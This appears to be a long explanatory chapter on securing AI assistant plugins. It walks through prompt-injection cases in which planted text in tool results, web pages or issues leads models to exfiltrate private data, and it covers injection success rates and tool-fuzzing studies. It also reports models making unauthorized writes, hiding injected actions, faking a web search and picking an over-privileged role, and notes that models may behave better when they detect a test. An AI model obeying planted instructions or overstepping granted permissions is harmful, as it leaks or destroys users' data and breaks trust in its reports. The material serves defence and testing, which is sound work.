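Suppose the to-do service lets people add items by email, and a stranger finds out the address for the user's list. He sends an item containing instructions for AI assistants to email him the whole list. The next morning the user asks what she has to do today.

The model correctly calls `list_todos`, and the host adds the returned items to the context, including the stranger's. When the host runs the model again, the model may treat that item as part of its task and request `email_list` with the stranger's address. The host sends the call using the user's login, and the service sends the list. The model then tells her about her day, perhaps without mentioning the email.

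A model can follow planted text because the user's request, the tool descriptions and the returned items all reach it as text in one context. Hosts can label the parts, and developers can train models to distrust instructions in tool results, but a model can still mistake planted text for a legitimate instruction. Help Net Security's *“Context bombs” can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* (2026) cites a December 2025 warning from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that language models do not inherently distinguish data from instructions. The centre contrasted this with SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs a website visitor's text as a command. Programmers can prevent that by sending the command and the text to the database separately. Language models have no equally reliable separation, so the centre thinks defenders may only ever be able to make prompt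 injection rarer or less harmful.

### The confused deputy

The stranger had no right to email the list, but the host did, because the user had connected her account. Security researchers call a program a confused deputy when it has authority from one person and someone else tricks it into using that authority.

The problem is older than language models. Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained*, by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, compares it to cross-site request forgery, in which a web page makes a visitor's browser send a request she didn't intend. The page might make the browser change her home router's firewall settings. The router accepts the request because it comes from her browser.

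Like the router, the to-do service cannot tell from a request who wanted it made. It receives an `email_list` request with a valid login and an email address whether the user asked the model to send her list to her sister or the stranger's item caused the call. The service can check that the account is allowed to email the list, but the two requests differ only in the address.

Permission checks still limit the damage, since a model can't misuse access it doesn't have. If the user had connected her account with read-only access, the service would have rejected the request to send the email. But a write tool needs write access to work, so the service can't reject every such request. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, recommends treating the model as an untrusted code generator whose output other software must check before acting on it.

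### Two demonstrations with ChatGPT plugins

Rehberger first noticed the problem when a web page caused ChatGPT to search for flights through the Expedia plugin, although the user had only asked ChatGPT to read the page. An unwanted flight search does little harm, so he looked for a plugin with access to private data. Zapier's plugin could read a user's email and connect to services such as Slack and Google Drive.

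In May 2023 Rehberger demonstrated an attack that combined Zapier with WebPilot, a plugin for reading web pages. When a user asked ChatGPT to open a page Rehberger had prepared, text on the page led ChatGPT to fetch the user's latest email through Zapier and summarise it. ChatGPT then added the summary to a web address on the attacker's server and had WebPilot open that address, which sent the summary to the attacker. Simon Willison's *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen* described this as the first working demonstration he had seen of an attack on ChatGPT plugins that took private data.

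Anyone who can add text to a page, for example in a comment, could try the same attack without owning the page. Zapier responded quickly by requiring users to confirm such actions while logged in. Without the login requirement, planted text could have led ChatGPT to open a confirmation link by itself.

Rehberger later demonstrated an attack that changed data as well as reading it. Chat with Code, the plugin that had accidentally created an issue on a user's GitHub project, could also act on the user's other repositories. A malicious page made ChatGPT use the plugin to switch all of a user's private repositories to public. The user could make them private again, but could not delete copies other people had already taken.

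Chat with Code's release in OpenAI's store did not show that it was safe. Of the 445 approved plugins Rehberger counted, 51 used OAuth, which suggested that they could act for the user or see private data. He tried a few of these and found more with the same weakness, though he doesn't give a failure rate. According to Embrace The Red, he had contacted OpenAI about such problems at least four times over several months, with little response. OpenAI later removed Chat with Code for not asking for confirmation, but other vulnerable plugins stayed in the store.

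### Leaks through read tools

The attack on Zapier users needed no write tool. Zapier fetched an email and WebPilot fetched a page, and each did what its users expected. The leak was possible because a web address can contain text, and the server receives the whole address with the request. A host that asked for confirmation only before write calls would have allowed both calls. Of the three tool annotations, `openWorldHint` comes closest to covering this danger, because it marks tools that can contact arbitrary outside parties.

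In this respect, plugins are more exposed than browsers are in cross-site request forgery, an older attack. Embrace The Red points out that the browser attack is mainly a danger for requests that change something, whereas a model can fetch private data for an attacker and then pass it on.

The planted text can be invisible to the user. SecurityWeek's *GitHub Copilot Chat Flaw Leaked Data From Private Repositories* describes how Omer Mayraz of Legit Security put instructions in comments that GitHub hides when it displays a page. The repository's owner got the usual notification but couldn't see the comment, while the Copilot Chat assistant could read it. By also bypassing one of GitHub's browser protections, Mayraz extracted access keys and descriptions of unfixed security flaws from private repositories.

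A single plugin can also be enough for an attack. BeyondMachines describes an attack on people who connect an assistant to their GitHub account through MCP. The attacker opens an issue in the user's public repository, where strangers are normally welcome to report problems. The user later asks the assistant to go through the open issues. The text in the attacker's issue can lead the model to read the user's private repositories and copy their contents into a pull request, a proposed change that anyone can view if the repository is public.

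All these leaks combine text from an outsider, access to private data and some way to send the data out. A developer who reviews the tools one at a time could reasonably approve each of them, because reading issues, letting owners read their private code and proposing changes through pull requests are all useful.

### The flaws in Anthropic's Git server

In January 2026 the security company Cyata disclosed three flaws in `mcp-server-git`, Anthropic's reference MCP server for Git, a program that records the history of a project's files. Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server* explains that an attacker could exploit them in the server's default configuration through prompt injection, for instance by planting text in a project's README file.

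| Part of the server | Missing check | Possible result | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| `git_init`, which creates a repository | Whether the folder was a permitted one | Git tools could work on, and read from, any folder the server could reach | Anthropic removed the tool |
| `--repository`, a setting that limits the server to one repository | Whether each call stayed inside that repository | Calls could reach other repositories on the computer | The server compares the two locations before acting |
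| `git_diff` and `git_checkout`, which compare and switch between versions | Whether an input was a version name or a command option | A call could overwrite files | The server rejects inputs that look like options or match no version |

The server did not enforce its `--repository` setting. Even if a careful user had restricted it to one harmless project, it would still have accepted a call that named another. Ordinary use would rarely reveal this, because a model working on the chosen project doesn't need to name a different one.

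Combining the Git server with file tools was worse. Git lets a repository's settings specify a command to run when Git processes certain files. The Git server had no tool for writing those settings, and Anthropic's separate Filesystem server could write files but had no tool for running commands. If a user had installed both, planted text could lead the model to create a repository with the Git server, write the settings with the Filesystem server, and then have Git run the attacker's command. Many coding programs can write files without the Filesystem server, so in those programs installing the Git server alone could be enough for the attack.

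Anthropic's handling of the reports suggests that a flaw in a single tool is easy to underestimate. Cyata first reported the missing folder checks on June 24, 2025, and showed that they let the model read files it should not have seen. The next day the report was closed as "informative", a label for findings that don't require a fix. On July 6, Cyata reported that files could be overwritten and commands run. Anthropic reopened the case that month and accepted it on September 10.

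The public advisories date from December 17, 2025, about a month before the press coverage. Cyata gives the same date for the fix, but part of it seems to have come earlier. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68143* (2025), a notice from Spain's cybersecurity institute, says that version 2025.9.25 removed `git_init` because the server was meant to work only on existing repositories. That version still had the other two flaws. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68144* (2025) lists the check on command options under version 2025.12.17, and GitLab lists the check on the `--repository` setting under 2025.12.18, so of these versions only 2025.12.18 is safe from all three flaws.

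INCIBE describes two flaws and rates both as medium severity. Those ratings may be fair for each flaw alone, but they are a poor guide to the risk for someone who had also installed a file tool. Techzine advises organisations to judge an agent's permissions as a whole instead of tool by tool.

### How often current models follow planted instructions

Models differ widely in how often they follow planted instructions. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published tests in which Google's Gemini 4 Argon followed them 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Anthropic's models did almost as well. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, whose weights anyone can download, followed them 94.3% of the time. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports a figure of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi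 K3.1 Pro. The safety of the same to-do manager could therefore depend heavily on which model its host runs.

The number of attempts matters too. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results that Anthropic published in July: an attacker succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 0.2% of cases with one attempt and 2.0% within 15. If a single attempt succeeds with probability *p* and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

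1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

With *p* at 0.2% and *k* at 15, this gives about 3%. The measured rate of 2.0% is lower, probably because no attempt works in some situations, but it is still ten times the rate for one attempt. An attacker can also reach many people with one text. If 10,000 users' assistants read the same poisoned page and 0.2% of them follow its instructions, 20 users are affected.

The most detailed evidence on agents that can change things comes from a public competition that Gray Swan ran with AI companies and government institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made 271,588 attack attempts against 13 models. In one of the 41 scenarios, a user asked an assistant to check for urgent emails, and a fake marketing email led it to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and omit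 it from its summary. In most scenarios, software checked whether the model had made the harmful tool call.

Every model failed sometimes, from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates may overstate the risk in everyday use, because participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which call they needed to cause. They may also understate it, because an attack normally counted only if the model's final answer concealed it. An attack that made the model send the email would not have counted if the answer then disclosed it. The rates also average over skilled and unskilled attackers.

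*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 mostly older models with a command line that let them edit files, install software and contact other computers. Planted instructions succeeded in 19.6% of runs on average. GPT-5 followed them in 26.3% of its runs, often treating them as a necessary step in the user's task. It still finished that task in 94.3% of the attacked runs, so a user who checked only whether the work was done would usually have seen nothing wrong.

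The host also affected whether attacks worked. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated 456 successful attacks in Claude Code and Codex CLI, using the same models and tasks, only 102 worked again. An attacker would write new text to suit those two hosts, though, so this result doesn't mean they are safe.

Results for the best models are encouraging. The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios using Anthropic's own software. But a developer usually can't choose which model her users run, and OpenAI has acknowledged that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

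### What an untested plugin adds

A developer who tries out her own plugin tends to fill it with her own data, such as a to-do list with milk and dentist appointments, none of it written to deceive the model. She could use `list_todos` and `email_list` together for weeks without learning what happens when a returned item contains an instruction.

Such trials also hide missing checks on inputs. In normal use, the model takes the item number for `delete_todo` from the list it has just read, so the item always belongs to the user. Everything appears to work even if the service never checks who owns an item. But planted text can supply any number, including one from somebody else's list. PortSwigger's *MCP server vulnerabilities* notes that an MCP server is a web API and can have the same flaws as any other, so the developer can't rely on the model to send only sensible inputs. The tool may also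 lack a confirmation step if the developer planned to add one just before release.

Obscurity may give an unreleased plugin only limited protection. Having few users makes it an unattractive target, and an attacker may not know what its tools can do, but he may not need to. The instructions in Rehberger's Zapier demonstration requested the latest email without naming the plugin, and ChatGPT selected which one to use. Plugins are convenient because the model matches requests to tool descriptions, but this matching would also let an attacker's general request for private information trigger a tool he had never heard of.

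The hardest thing for the developer to test is how her tools combine with other people's. Suppose a user already has ten plugins with four tools each. Adding the to-do manager's four tools creates 4 × 40 = 160 new pairs with the existing tools, or 320 if the order of the calls matters, as it does when one tool reads data and another sends it away. The developer doesn't know which ten plugins the user has. Even when Anthropic maintained both the Git and Filesystem servers, an outside company had to show what the two could do together.

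## Testing a plugin before release

The developer of the to-do manager can't test it alongside every other plugin her users might install, but she can test it on its own. She needs several kinds of test, because the model can call a tool at the wrong time or with the wrong inputs, the code can change more than it should, and the service can accept a request it should refuse.

A developer can check the code and the service without a model. OpenAI's *Connect and test your plugin* recommends using MCP Inspector, a program that calls a server's tools directly, to test ordinary inputs, edge cases, missing identifiers and empty results. OpenAI's planning guide adds unauthorized inputs to that list. It also tells developers to write down what each tool can change, which account or role the server must verify and how the tool should fail, so they can compare the test results with what they wrote.

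To test `delete_todo`, the tester needs two test accounts. Signed in to the first, she tries to delete an item that belongs to the second. She then sends an item number that doesn't exist, a word instead of a number, and finally an otherwise valid request with an expired login. The service should refuse all four requests. She should check both accounts' lists after each one, because an error message doesn't prove that nothing changed.

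### Direct, indirect and negative prompts

Testers need a set of realistic requests to check when the model calls a tool. OpenAI's *Optimize Metadata* recommends a "golden prompt set", a list of requests labelled with the correct behaviour. Direct prompts name the product, indirect prompts describe the result the user wants without naming the product, and negative prompts check whether the model calls the tool when it shouldn't. OpenAI's testing guide also suggests follow-up requests that reuse an identifier from an earlier result.

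Here is a small set of tests for `delete_todo`, using a list that contains item 4 ("Buy milk"), item 7 ("Buy milk powder for Anna"), and item 9 ("Dentist, Tuesday at 3").

| Kind | Request | Correct behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | "Delete 'Buy milk' in my to-do manager." | Delete item 4 |
| Indirect | "I've got the milk, you can cross it off." | Delete item 4, not item 7 |
| Follow-up | "Delete the second one", after the model has shown the list | Delete item 7, not item 2 |
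| Negative | "Which of my tasks could I drop this week?" | Call `list_todos` and delete nothing |
| Negative | "Write a note asking my team to delete their old tasks." | Write the note and call no tool |
| Negative | "Take Anna off my contacts." | Explain that the plugin can't do this and delete nothing |
| Negative | "I'm done with the dentist." | Ask what the user means and delete nothing |

A question about which tasks to drop should trigger `list_todos` but not `delete_todo`, so the developer has to label each prompt separately for each tool. She also needs to run the prompts in the host application her users will use. In the forum thread *Golden prompt set for ChatGPT Apps*, a developer reported that ChatGPT called a travel tool when asked for it by name but rarely when told "I want to book a trip", even though the same tests passed in a separate testing program.

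OpenAI advises developers to record the tool called, its inputs, the result and any confirmation for every prompt, and to change one field of the description at a time. If a developer changes two at once and the mistaken calls stop, she won't know which change stopped them.

### Precision and recall

Precision and recall summarise the results. Precision is the share of a tool's calls that were right, and recall is the share of the needed calls that the model got right.

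precision = right calls / all calls

recall = right calls / requests that needed a call

Suppose the developer runs 60 prompts, 20 of which ask for a deletion. The model deletes the right item in 17 of those, the wrong item in one, and nothing in two. It also deletes something in response to one of the other 40 prompts. Of its 19 calls, 17 are right, so precision is 89%. It handles 17 of the 20 deletion requests correctly, so recall is 85%. If she had checked only the name of the tool and not its inputs, she would have counted the wrong deletion as a success and reported 95% precision and 90% recall.

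A single accuracy score would not distinguish unnecessary calls from missed useful ones. In one of the tasks in *To Call or Not to Call* (2026), GPT-5.5 made both errors, which a developer would need to fix in opposite ways. OpenAI suggests getting good results on negative prompts before trying to increase recall slightly, an order that suits a tool that deletes data.

Precision can be much higher in a test than in use. If half of the test prompts need the tool, a model that makes 95% of the needed calls and has a false-call rate of 0.1% has a precision of 99.9%. In the earlier base-rate example, where only 1% of requests need the tool, its precision falls to 91%. The false-call rate is more useful to carry over from a test because it doesn't depend on how many of the developer's prompts need the tool.

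### How many negative prompts are enough

If the true false-call rate is *e* and the prompts are independent, the chance of seeing no false calls in *n* negative prompts is

(1 − *e*)^*n*.

With *e* at 1% and *n* at 300, this is about 4.9%. A tool with a false-call rate of 1% or more would therefore pass such a test less than one time in twenty, which is what it means for a clean result to bound the rate at 1% with 95% confidence. In general, the bound is close to 3/*n*. Medical researchers call this the rule of three, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for side effects that nobody in a trial experienced. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the exact sample sizes as 299 for a rate of 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%.

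The next table applies the bound to the base-rate example, in which 10,000 of 1,000,000 requests need `delete_todo` and the model correctly deletes something for 9,500 of them.

| Negative prompts with no false call | Highest rate still plausible | Unwanted deletions at that rate | Share of all deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | 99,000 | 91% |
| 300 | about 1% | 9,900 | 51% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | 990 | 9% |
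| 30,000 | about 0.01% | 99 | 1% |

These are upper limits, and the true rate could be zero. But a developer who has run 300 negative prompts without a false call still can't rule out that half of deletions would be unwanted.

A test with one false call needs more prompts to support the same bound, about 4,700 for a rate of 0.1%. The developer will probably rewrite the description after seeing the false call. A clean result on the same prompts would then be weak evidence, because she has fitted the description to them, so she needs new prompts for the final measurement.

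The prompts also have to be independent, which ten rewordings of one request are not. To correct for similar prompts, Kaur divides the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*, where *m* is the number of prompts in each group of similar ones and *ρ* is the correlation between results within a group. With a correlation of 0.1, 300 prompts in 30 groups of ten are equivalent to about 158 independent prompts, and the bound rises from 1% to about 1.9%. Kaur calls this a rough correction, but it shows why having a model paraphrase 30 prompts a hundred times each would not be equivalent to testing 3,000 independent prompts.

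### When test prompts do not resemble real use

The calculation applies only to requests like the ones in the test. Kaur points out that finding no failures in one population of prompts puts no upper limit on the failure rate in another, unless there is reason to think the two are alike.

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 1% of the requests that don't need the tool are near misses, which only resemble deletion requests, and that these cause all of the false calls. A developer could test 3,000 questions about weather and history, see no false calls and conclude that the rate is below 0.1%. But her test included no near misses, so she would have seen the same result even if the model deleted something on every near miss, which would make the real rate 1%.

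A developer can do better with far fewer prompts if she tests near misses, which are requests that resemble the plugin's task but shouldn't trigger it. If the model makes no false calls on 29 independent near misses, she can bound its false-call rate on near misses at about 10%, and so its overall rate at 0.1%. The overall bound depends on two guesses, that near misses are only 1% of the requests that shouldn't trigger the plugin and that the model makes no false calls on the rest. She would also have to write near misses as varied as the ones her users will type, which is hard to do from imagination.

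Real conversations help predict how a model will behave after release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) describes how OpenAI cut off ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. The resulting predictions of how often various kinds of misbehaviour would occur after release were off by a factor of 1.75 on average. With WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, they were off by a factor of 2.44.

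A plugin developer has no access to ChatGPT's logs, but she could draw negative prompts from the real conversations in WildChat. These would be more varied than prompts she wrote herself, though people may write differently to an assistant that can act for them. Sampling real conversations is also an inefficient way to find rare failures. Williams and colleagues note that a failure occurring once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million.

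### Testing with simulated tools

Testing a delete tool with thousands of prompts could do a lot of damage if the tool were connected to a real account. A simulated tool has the same name, description and inputs as the real one, but its calls have no effect outside the test. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), for example, the tools change only data in the testing program's memory and never contact a real service. Williams and colleagues argue that letting an unreleased model act on live systems would defeat the purpose of the test, since the test itself could cause the harm.

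ToolEmu, which Ruan and colleagues introduced in 2023, used language models for the whole simulation. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that one model acts as the agent and picks a tool and its inputs. A second model makes up the result the tool would have returned, and the agent continues from there. A third model then scores the agent for safety and helpfulness. Nobody has to build the tools, so adding a new one takes little more than a description.

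ToolEmu has 144 test cases covering 36 sets of tools and nine types of risk, according to *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025). The requests are harmless but leave out important information, and the simulation can create situations in which a careless assumption does damage. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) report in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* that even the safest agent failed 23.9% of the time, and that 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu identified were confirmed as real-world risks. Nearly a third were not, which is a drawback of using one model to simulate the service and another to judge the outcome.

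A newer benchmark, SABENCH, from *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), replaces the judge with fixed rules. Each of its 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks comes with a starting state, a goal and a list of the writes the user authorized. After the agent finishes, software replays the agent's successful writes on the starting state and checks whether they meet the goal. It separately checks for any write that isn't on the list. An agent that cancels one meeting as asked, and then the whole series, meets the goal but fails the second check.

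The researchers ran 11 models on every task, and 15.2% of the 2,211 runs included an unauthorized write. Ambiguous requests caused the most trouble. The models were told to ask a question if a request was ambiguous, but in 38.8% of those runs they changed something without asking. For example, when a user asked for Alice's email about a plan to be forwarded, and Alice had sent two with the same subject, some models picked one without asking which.

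Excluding ambiguous tasks, 4.1% of runs that met the goal also included an unauthorized write. The figure is 12.8% with ambiguous tasks included, but this is an overstatement because those tasks have no goal and automatically count as meeting it. A model's success rate is a poor guide to how often it makes unauthorized writes. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 met the goal in 88.1% and 87.6% of runs, but made unauthorized writes in 7.5% and 23.9%.

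The rate was 21.0% when related records were spread across several tools and 9.4% when the target stood alone, so a test list with three unrelated items is probably too easy. These rates are not estimates for ordinary office work, because the researchers built a trap into every task. The researchers also counted any write outside the user's permission, even if it would have done no harm.

The to-do manager's developer could copy this method on a small scale by listing the changes permitted for each prompt, then comparing the to-do list before and after the prompt runs. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, propose three rules that software can check from a log of calls. A destructive call must follow a proposal that the user confirmed, a call such as `add_todo` must not be repeated if that would create a duplicate, and every write must follow a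 read of the data it changes. They trained small models to follow such rules in a simulated office with a task list, and found that the habit of confirming carried over only partly to unfamiliar tools. A model that asks before deleting a calendar event might therefore not ask before calling `delete_todo`.

A simulation can mislead if the real service behaves differently, for instance if the real list renumbers its items and the simulated one doesn't. Models may also behave better when they can tell they are in a test. When Williams and colleagues had a model sort conversations into tests and real use, it labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the runs from each type of conventional test and about 5% of real conversations.

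More realistic simulated tools can make a test harder to distinguish from real use. In simulated coding sessions, OpenAI gave the model that simulated the tools a copy of the code, examples of past results and read-only access to network services. Another model then tried to pick the real session from a pair containing one real and one simulated session. It wrongly chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, up from 11.6% without these additions. A rate of 50% would mean it could not tell them apart.

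### The study of 253 vulnerabilities

Prompts from cooperative users rarely contain the inputs an attacker would choose. Fuzzing covers some of this gap by automatically sending a program large numbers of odd or hostile inputs. *ToFu* (Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Pennsylvania State University, the University of Montpellier and Dartmouth College, reports the results of fuzzing tools on MCP servers. News reports covered the results in October 2026, including Divya (2026), in *Researchers Discover 253 Security Vulnerabilities Across 343 AI Agent Tools*.

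ToFu, the researchers' program, runs the tools, unlike the detector that reads descriptions and code and compares them. An ordinary fuzzer looks for crashes, but a tool can open a file it should never touch without crashing, so ToFu uses the tool's description to decide what to look for. A language model reads the description and selects suitable checks from a collection of 74. If an input is a path to a file in a particular folder, for example, one check is whether the tool ever opens a file outside that folder. The model also writes the first test inputs, which the fuzzer varies for 60 seconds per tool. Fixed code decides whether a tool has failed a check.

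Tests of 273 servers turned up 508 possible bugs. The researchers reproduced them and read the code, then dismissed 103 as harmless and removed 152 duplicates, which left 253. Because one bug can affect several tools, these affected 343 tools on 118 of the servers.

| Bug | Number | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reflected output | 115 | The tool returns the caller's text without making it safe to display |
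| Path traversal | 64 | The tool reaches files outside the permitted folder |
| Log injection | 58 | The caller's text can create false entries in a log |
| Server-side request forgery | 7 | The tool contacts an address it should refuse |
| Data exfiltration | 5 | The tool sends out sensitive data |
| Command injection | 3 | The tool runs the caller's text as a command |
| Leftover temporary file | 1 | The tool fails to delete a file it created |

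About two thirds of the bugs are reflected output or log injection, which usually do less direct damage than bugs that let an attacker reach a private file or run a command. The headline number therefore makes the servers look somewhat worse than they are. The 343 tools are about 10% of the 3,405 on those servers, but this understates the bug rate because ToFu managed to run only some of the tools. Each of three later repeat runs reached about 1,500 tools.

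ToFu could not properly test many tools that needed a login. On one server, 122 of the 123 tools it tried failed at sign-in. Most plugins that wrap a commercial service also need a login, so the study covers them poorly. *Exposed by Design* (2026) tested 414 servers that were already live on the internet, and its findings led to 68 registered vulnerabilities.

Ananto and colleagues showed one way an attacker could make a model send the harmful inputs, though they did not show that a model would send them in each case. The attacker writes text in exactly the format of a tool call and asks the model to repeat it, and the host's software mistakes the repeated text for a real call. This worked in all six agent frameworks they tried.

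Four servers damaged the researchers' own machine during testing. One deleted files outside its workspace, and another closed terminal sessions it had not opened. Anyone who fuzzes a write tool should do it in an isolated environment with nothing valuable in it. ToFu tests one call at a time, so it would miss a fault that appears only after a sequence of calls, such as two deletions in a row from a list whose items are renumbered after each deletion.

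### What a directory review checks

A developer must submit a plugin for review before it can appear in OpenAI's public directory. OpenAI's *Submit plugins* requires the address of the live server, the three annotations for every tool, and at least five positive and three negative test cases, each with its expected behaviour. If the plugin needs a login, the developer must supply a demo account that reviewers can use without a code sent to her phone.

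OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements* explains that a scan first copies the tools' descriptions, inputs and annotations from the server. OpenAI may then use automated scans or manual review. Common reasons for rejection are that reviewers can't connect, that a test case gives the wrong result, and that an annotation doesn't match what the tool does.

Eight test cases can show that a plugin works, but not that false calls are rare. By the same calculation as before, a plugin that makes no false calls on three negative prompts could still have a false-call rate as high as 63%, and the developer chose those prompts herself.

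After a plugin is published, OpenAI regularly fetches its list of tools, removes deleted ones at once, and holds back new or changed ones until they pass automated checks. A change to a tool's code can still reach users unchecked if the tool's description stays the same.

A new model can also change how an approved plugin behaves. When OpenAI released GPT-5.1, the model began using ChatGPT's browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues found that their simulation would have revealed this before release. For GPT-5.4, it predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the actual rate was 35.2, mainly because the simulated environment did not match the real one. A plugin developer has much less data than OpenAI, so she should rerun her test prompts whenever the host changes its model.

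OpenAI also advises running the tests again after adding tools, but a developer can't do that for plugins that users install from other developers. The review doesn't cover those plugins either, and its demo account will contain no planted instructions unless the developer adds some.

A dishonest developer can program her server to recognise the demo account that reviewers use, because she created it. The server can then behave properly for reviewers while copying everyone else's data.

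## Limits that hold when the model makes a wrong call

Tests and reviews make wrong calls rarer, but a plugin with enough users will still receive some. A developer can add limits that work even when the model has chosen the wrong tool.

Suppose the to-do manager's developer has released `delete_all`, which she wrote to clear her test data, as a tool. A user with 40 items on her list wants help planning her week and writes "I want to start fresh on Monday". The model responds by requesting `delete_all`.

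| Limit | Effect on the call | What still gets past |
|---|---|---|
| Tool not offered | The model has no `delete_all` to request | Forty separate `delete_todo` calls |
| Read-only credential | The service refuses every deletion | Leaks of anything the credential can read |
| Server-side check of user and scope | The service refuses deletions this user hasn't permitted | Deletion of her own list, if she has permitted it |
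| Input validation | The service refuses inputs outside set bounds | A valid request for the wrong item |
| Confirmation | The call waits until the user agrees | A call she approves without reading |
| Delayed or reversible deletion | The user can get the items back | A loss nobody notices in time |
| Audit log | None, but there is a record of the call | Every call |

### Removing the tool or the permission

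The easiest limit is for the developer to leave `delete_all` off the server's list of tools. An organisation can also remove tools for its own staff. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026) explains that administrators of a ChatGPT workspace can switch an app's read and write actions on or off, as groups or one at a time. Switching on both groups also selects a setting that enables any action the developer adds later. If an administrator did this when the to-do manager could only list and add items, and the developer later added `delete_all`, her colleagues might get it without her having seen it. She can instead choose to review new actions before they are enabled.

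A credential that can't delete is a stronger limit. When a user connects her account through OAuth, the service issues a token with scopes, which are named permissions such as reading or deleting items. Under the principle of least privilege, a plugin requests only the scopes it needs. If the token has only the reading scope, the service refuses a `delete_all` call regardless of why the model made it.

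OpenAI also advises developers to discourage misuse in their tool descriptions, such as by writing "Do not use to delete records". This can reduce mistaken calls, but everything else in the model's context also influences it, including any planted text that contradicts the description. A stranger who calls the API directly never sees the description. The service's token check applies whether or not anyone reads or follows it.

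In the earlier base-rate example, the model made 990 unwanted deletions in a million requests. If a warning in the description prevented nine in ten of them, 99 would remain. A read-only token would prevent them all, but it would also block the 9,500 deletions that users wanted. The developer could instead request the deletion scope only when a user first asks to delete something, so that people who just read and add items never grant it.

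The model shouldn't choose the scopes itself. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an internal case in which Claude was asked to set up read-only access to billing data and chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account, but an automatic check stopped it.

### Checking each call at the service

The service has to check whether the token is valid, whose list the call would change, and whether the token's scopes include deletion. OpenAI tells developers to enforce scopes on every tool call. A check made only when the user connects her account would miss a permission she later withdrew.

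For `delete_all`, the check on the user matters most. If the plugin's server used one administrator credential for all its customers and let the model fill in the account name, a wrong name would empty another customer's list. If the server instead passes on each user's own token, a wrong call can empty only the lists that user is allowed to empty, though these may include one shared with family.

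ChatGPT keeps these tokens out of the model's input, so planted text can't make the model reveal them. It can also present a certificate that lets a server confirm a connection comes from ChatGPT. This check could have blocked the outside requests that 173 of the old ChatGPT plugins answered. The certificate doesn't identify the user, so OpenAI recommends using OAuth as well.

Input validation can't limit `delete_all`, because the tool takes no inputs. The developer could replace it with a `delete_items` tool that requires a list of item numbers and accepts at most ten. The service could then refuse a request to delete 40 items, or one that includes an item from someone else's list. The model might split the 40 into four requests of ten, so the service would also need to limit deletions per hour.

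Administrators can add their own rules, which OpenAI calls parameter constraints. OpenAI's example is an email tool that accepts only recipients at an approved domain. A similar rule on `email_list` would have prevented the tool from emailing the list to the stranger who planted the item. ChatGPT also receives the rule in advance, so it can explain the restriction to the user, who might otherwise see only an error. The rule wouldn't block a message to the wrong colleague at an approved domain.

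### What a confirmation has to show

Only the user knows what she meant by "start fresh", so asking her can catch mistakes that checks on tokens or inputs would miss. A prompt that reads "Allow To-do Manager to run delete_all?" gives her little information for deciding. She needs to see which list the call would empty, how many items it holds, some of their names, and whether she can restore them. The service has to supply most of this, since the host may never have read the list.

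The MCP standard has a similar rule for installing a local server, a program that the host starts on the user's computer. *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation* (Delimarsky, 2025) requires hosts that offer one-click installation to show a warning and the exact command with all its arguments. The host may not shorten the command, since the dangerous part could be at the end, and it must wait for the user to approve the command by clicking or ticking something. Delimarsky accepts that some users will approve malicious commands anyway.

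Software outside the model should enforce the confirmation. A model told to ask first may fail to do so, or may mistake a planted sentence for the user's agreement. The tool description can't guarantee confirmation either, since the exchange tool skipped the approval it was described as requiring. Developers also can't rely on the host. OpenAI states that ChatGPT requires confirmation for external writes, but the same document lists workspace settings under which ChatGPT asks only before important actions or allows broader use of an app.

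For a call as drastic as `delete_all`, the service itself should hold the request until the user approves it in the service's own app or website. Her approval shouldn't pass through the model, which could make one up. It should also cover only the 40 items she saw. If her sister adds another item before she approves, the service should keep that item or ask again.

### Approval by habit

People who see many prompts tend to approve them without reading them, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, because most of the commands were probably safe. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests that they read plans more carefully, though a plan also contains more to disagree with.

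In a controlled experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, so fatigue made testers less careful, but most approved the command even early on. The testers had none of their own work at stake, and people may take more care with their own files.

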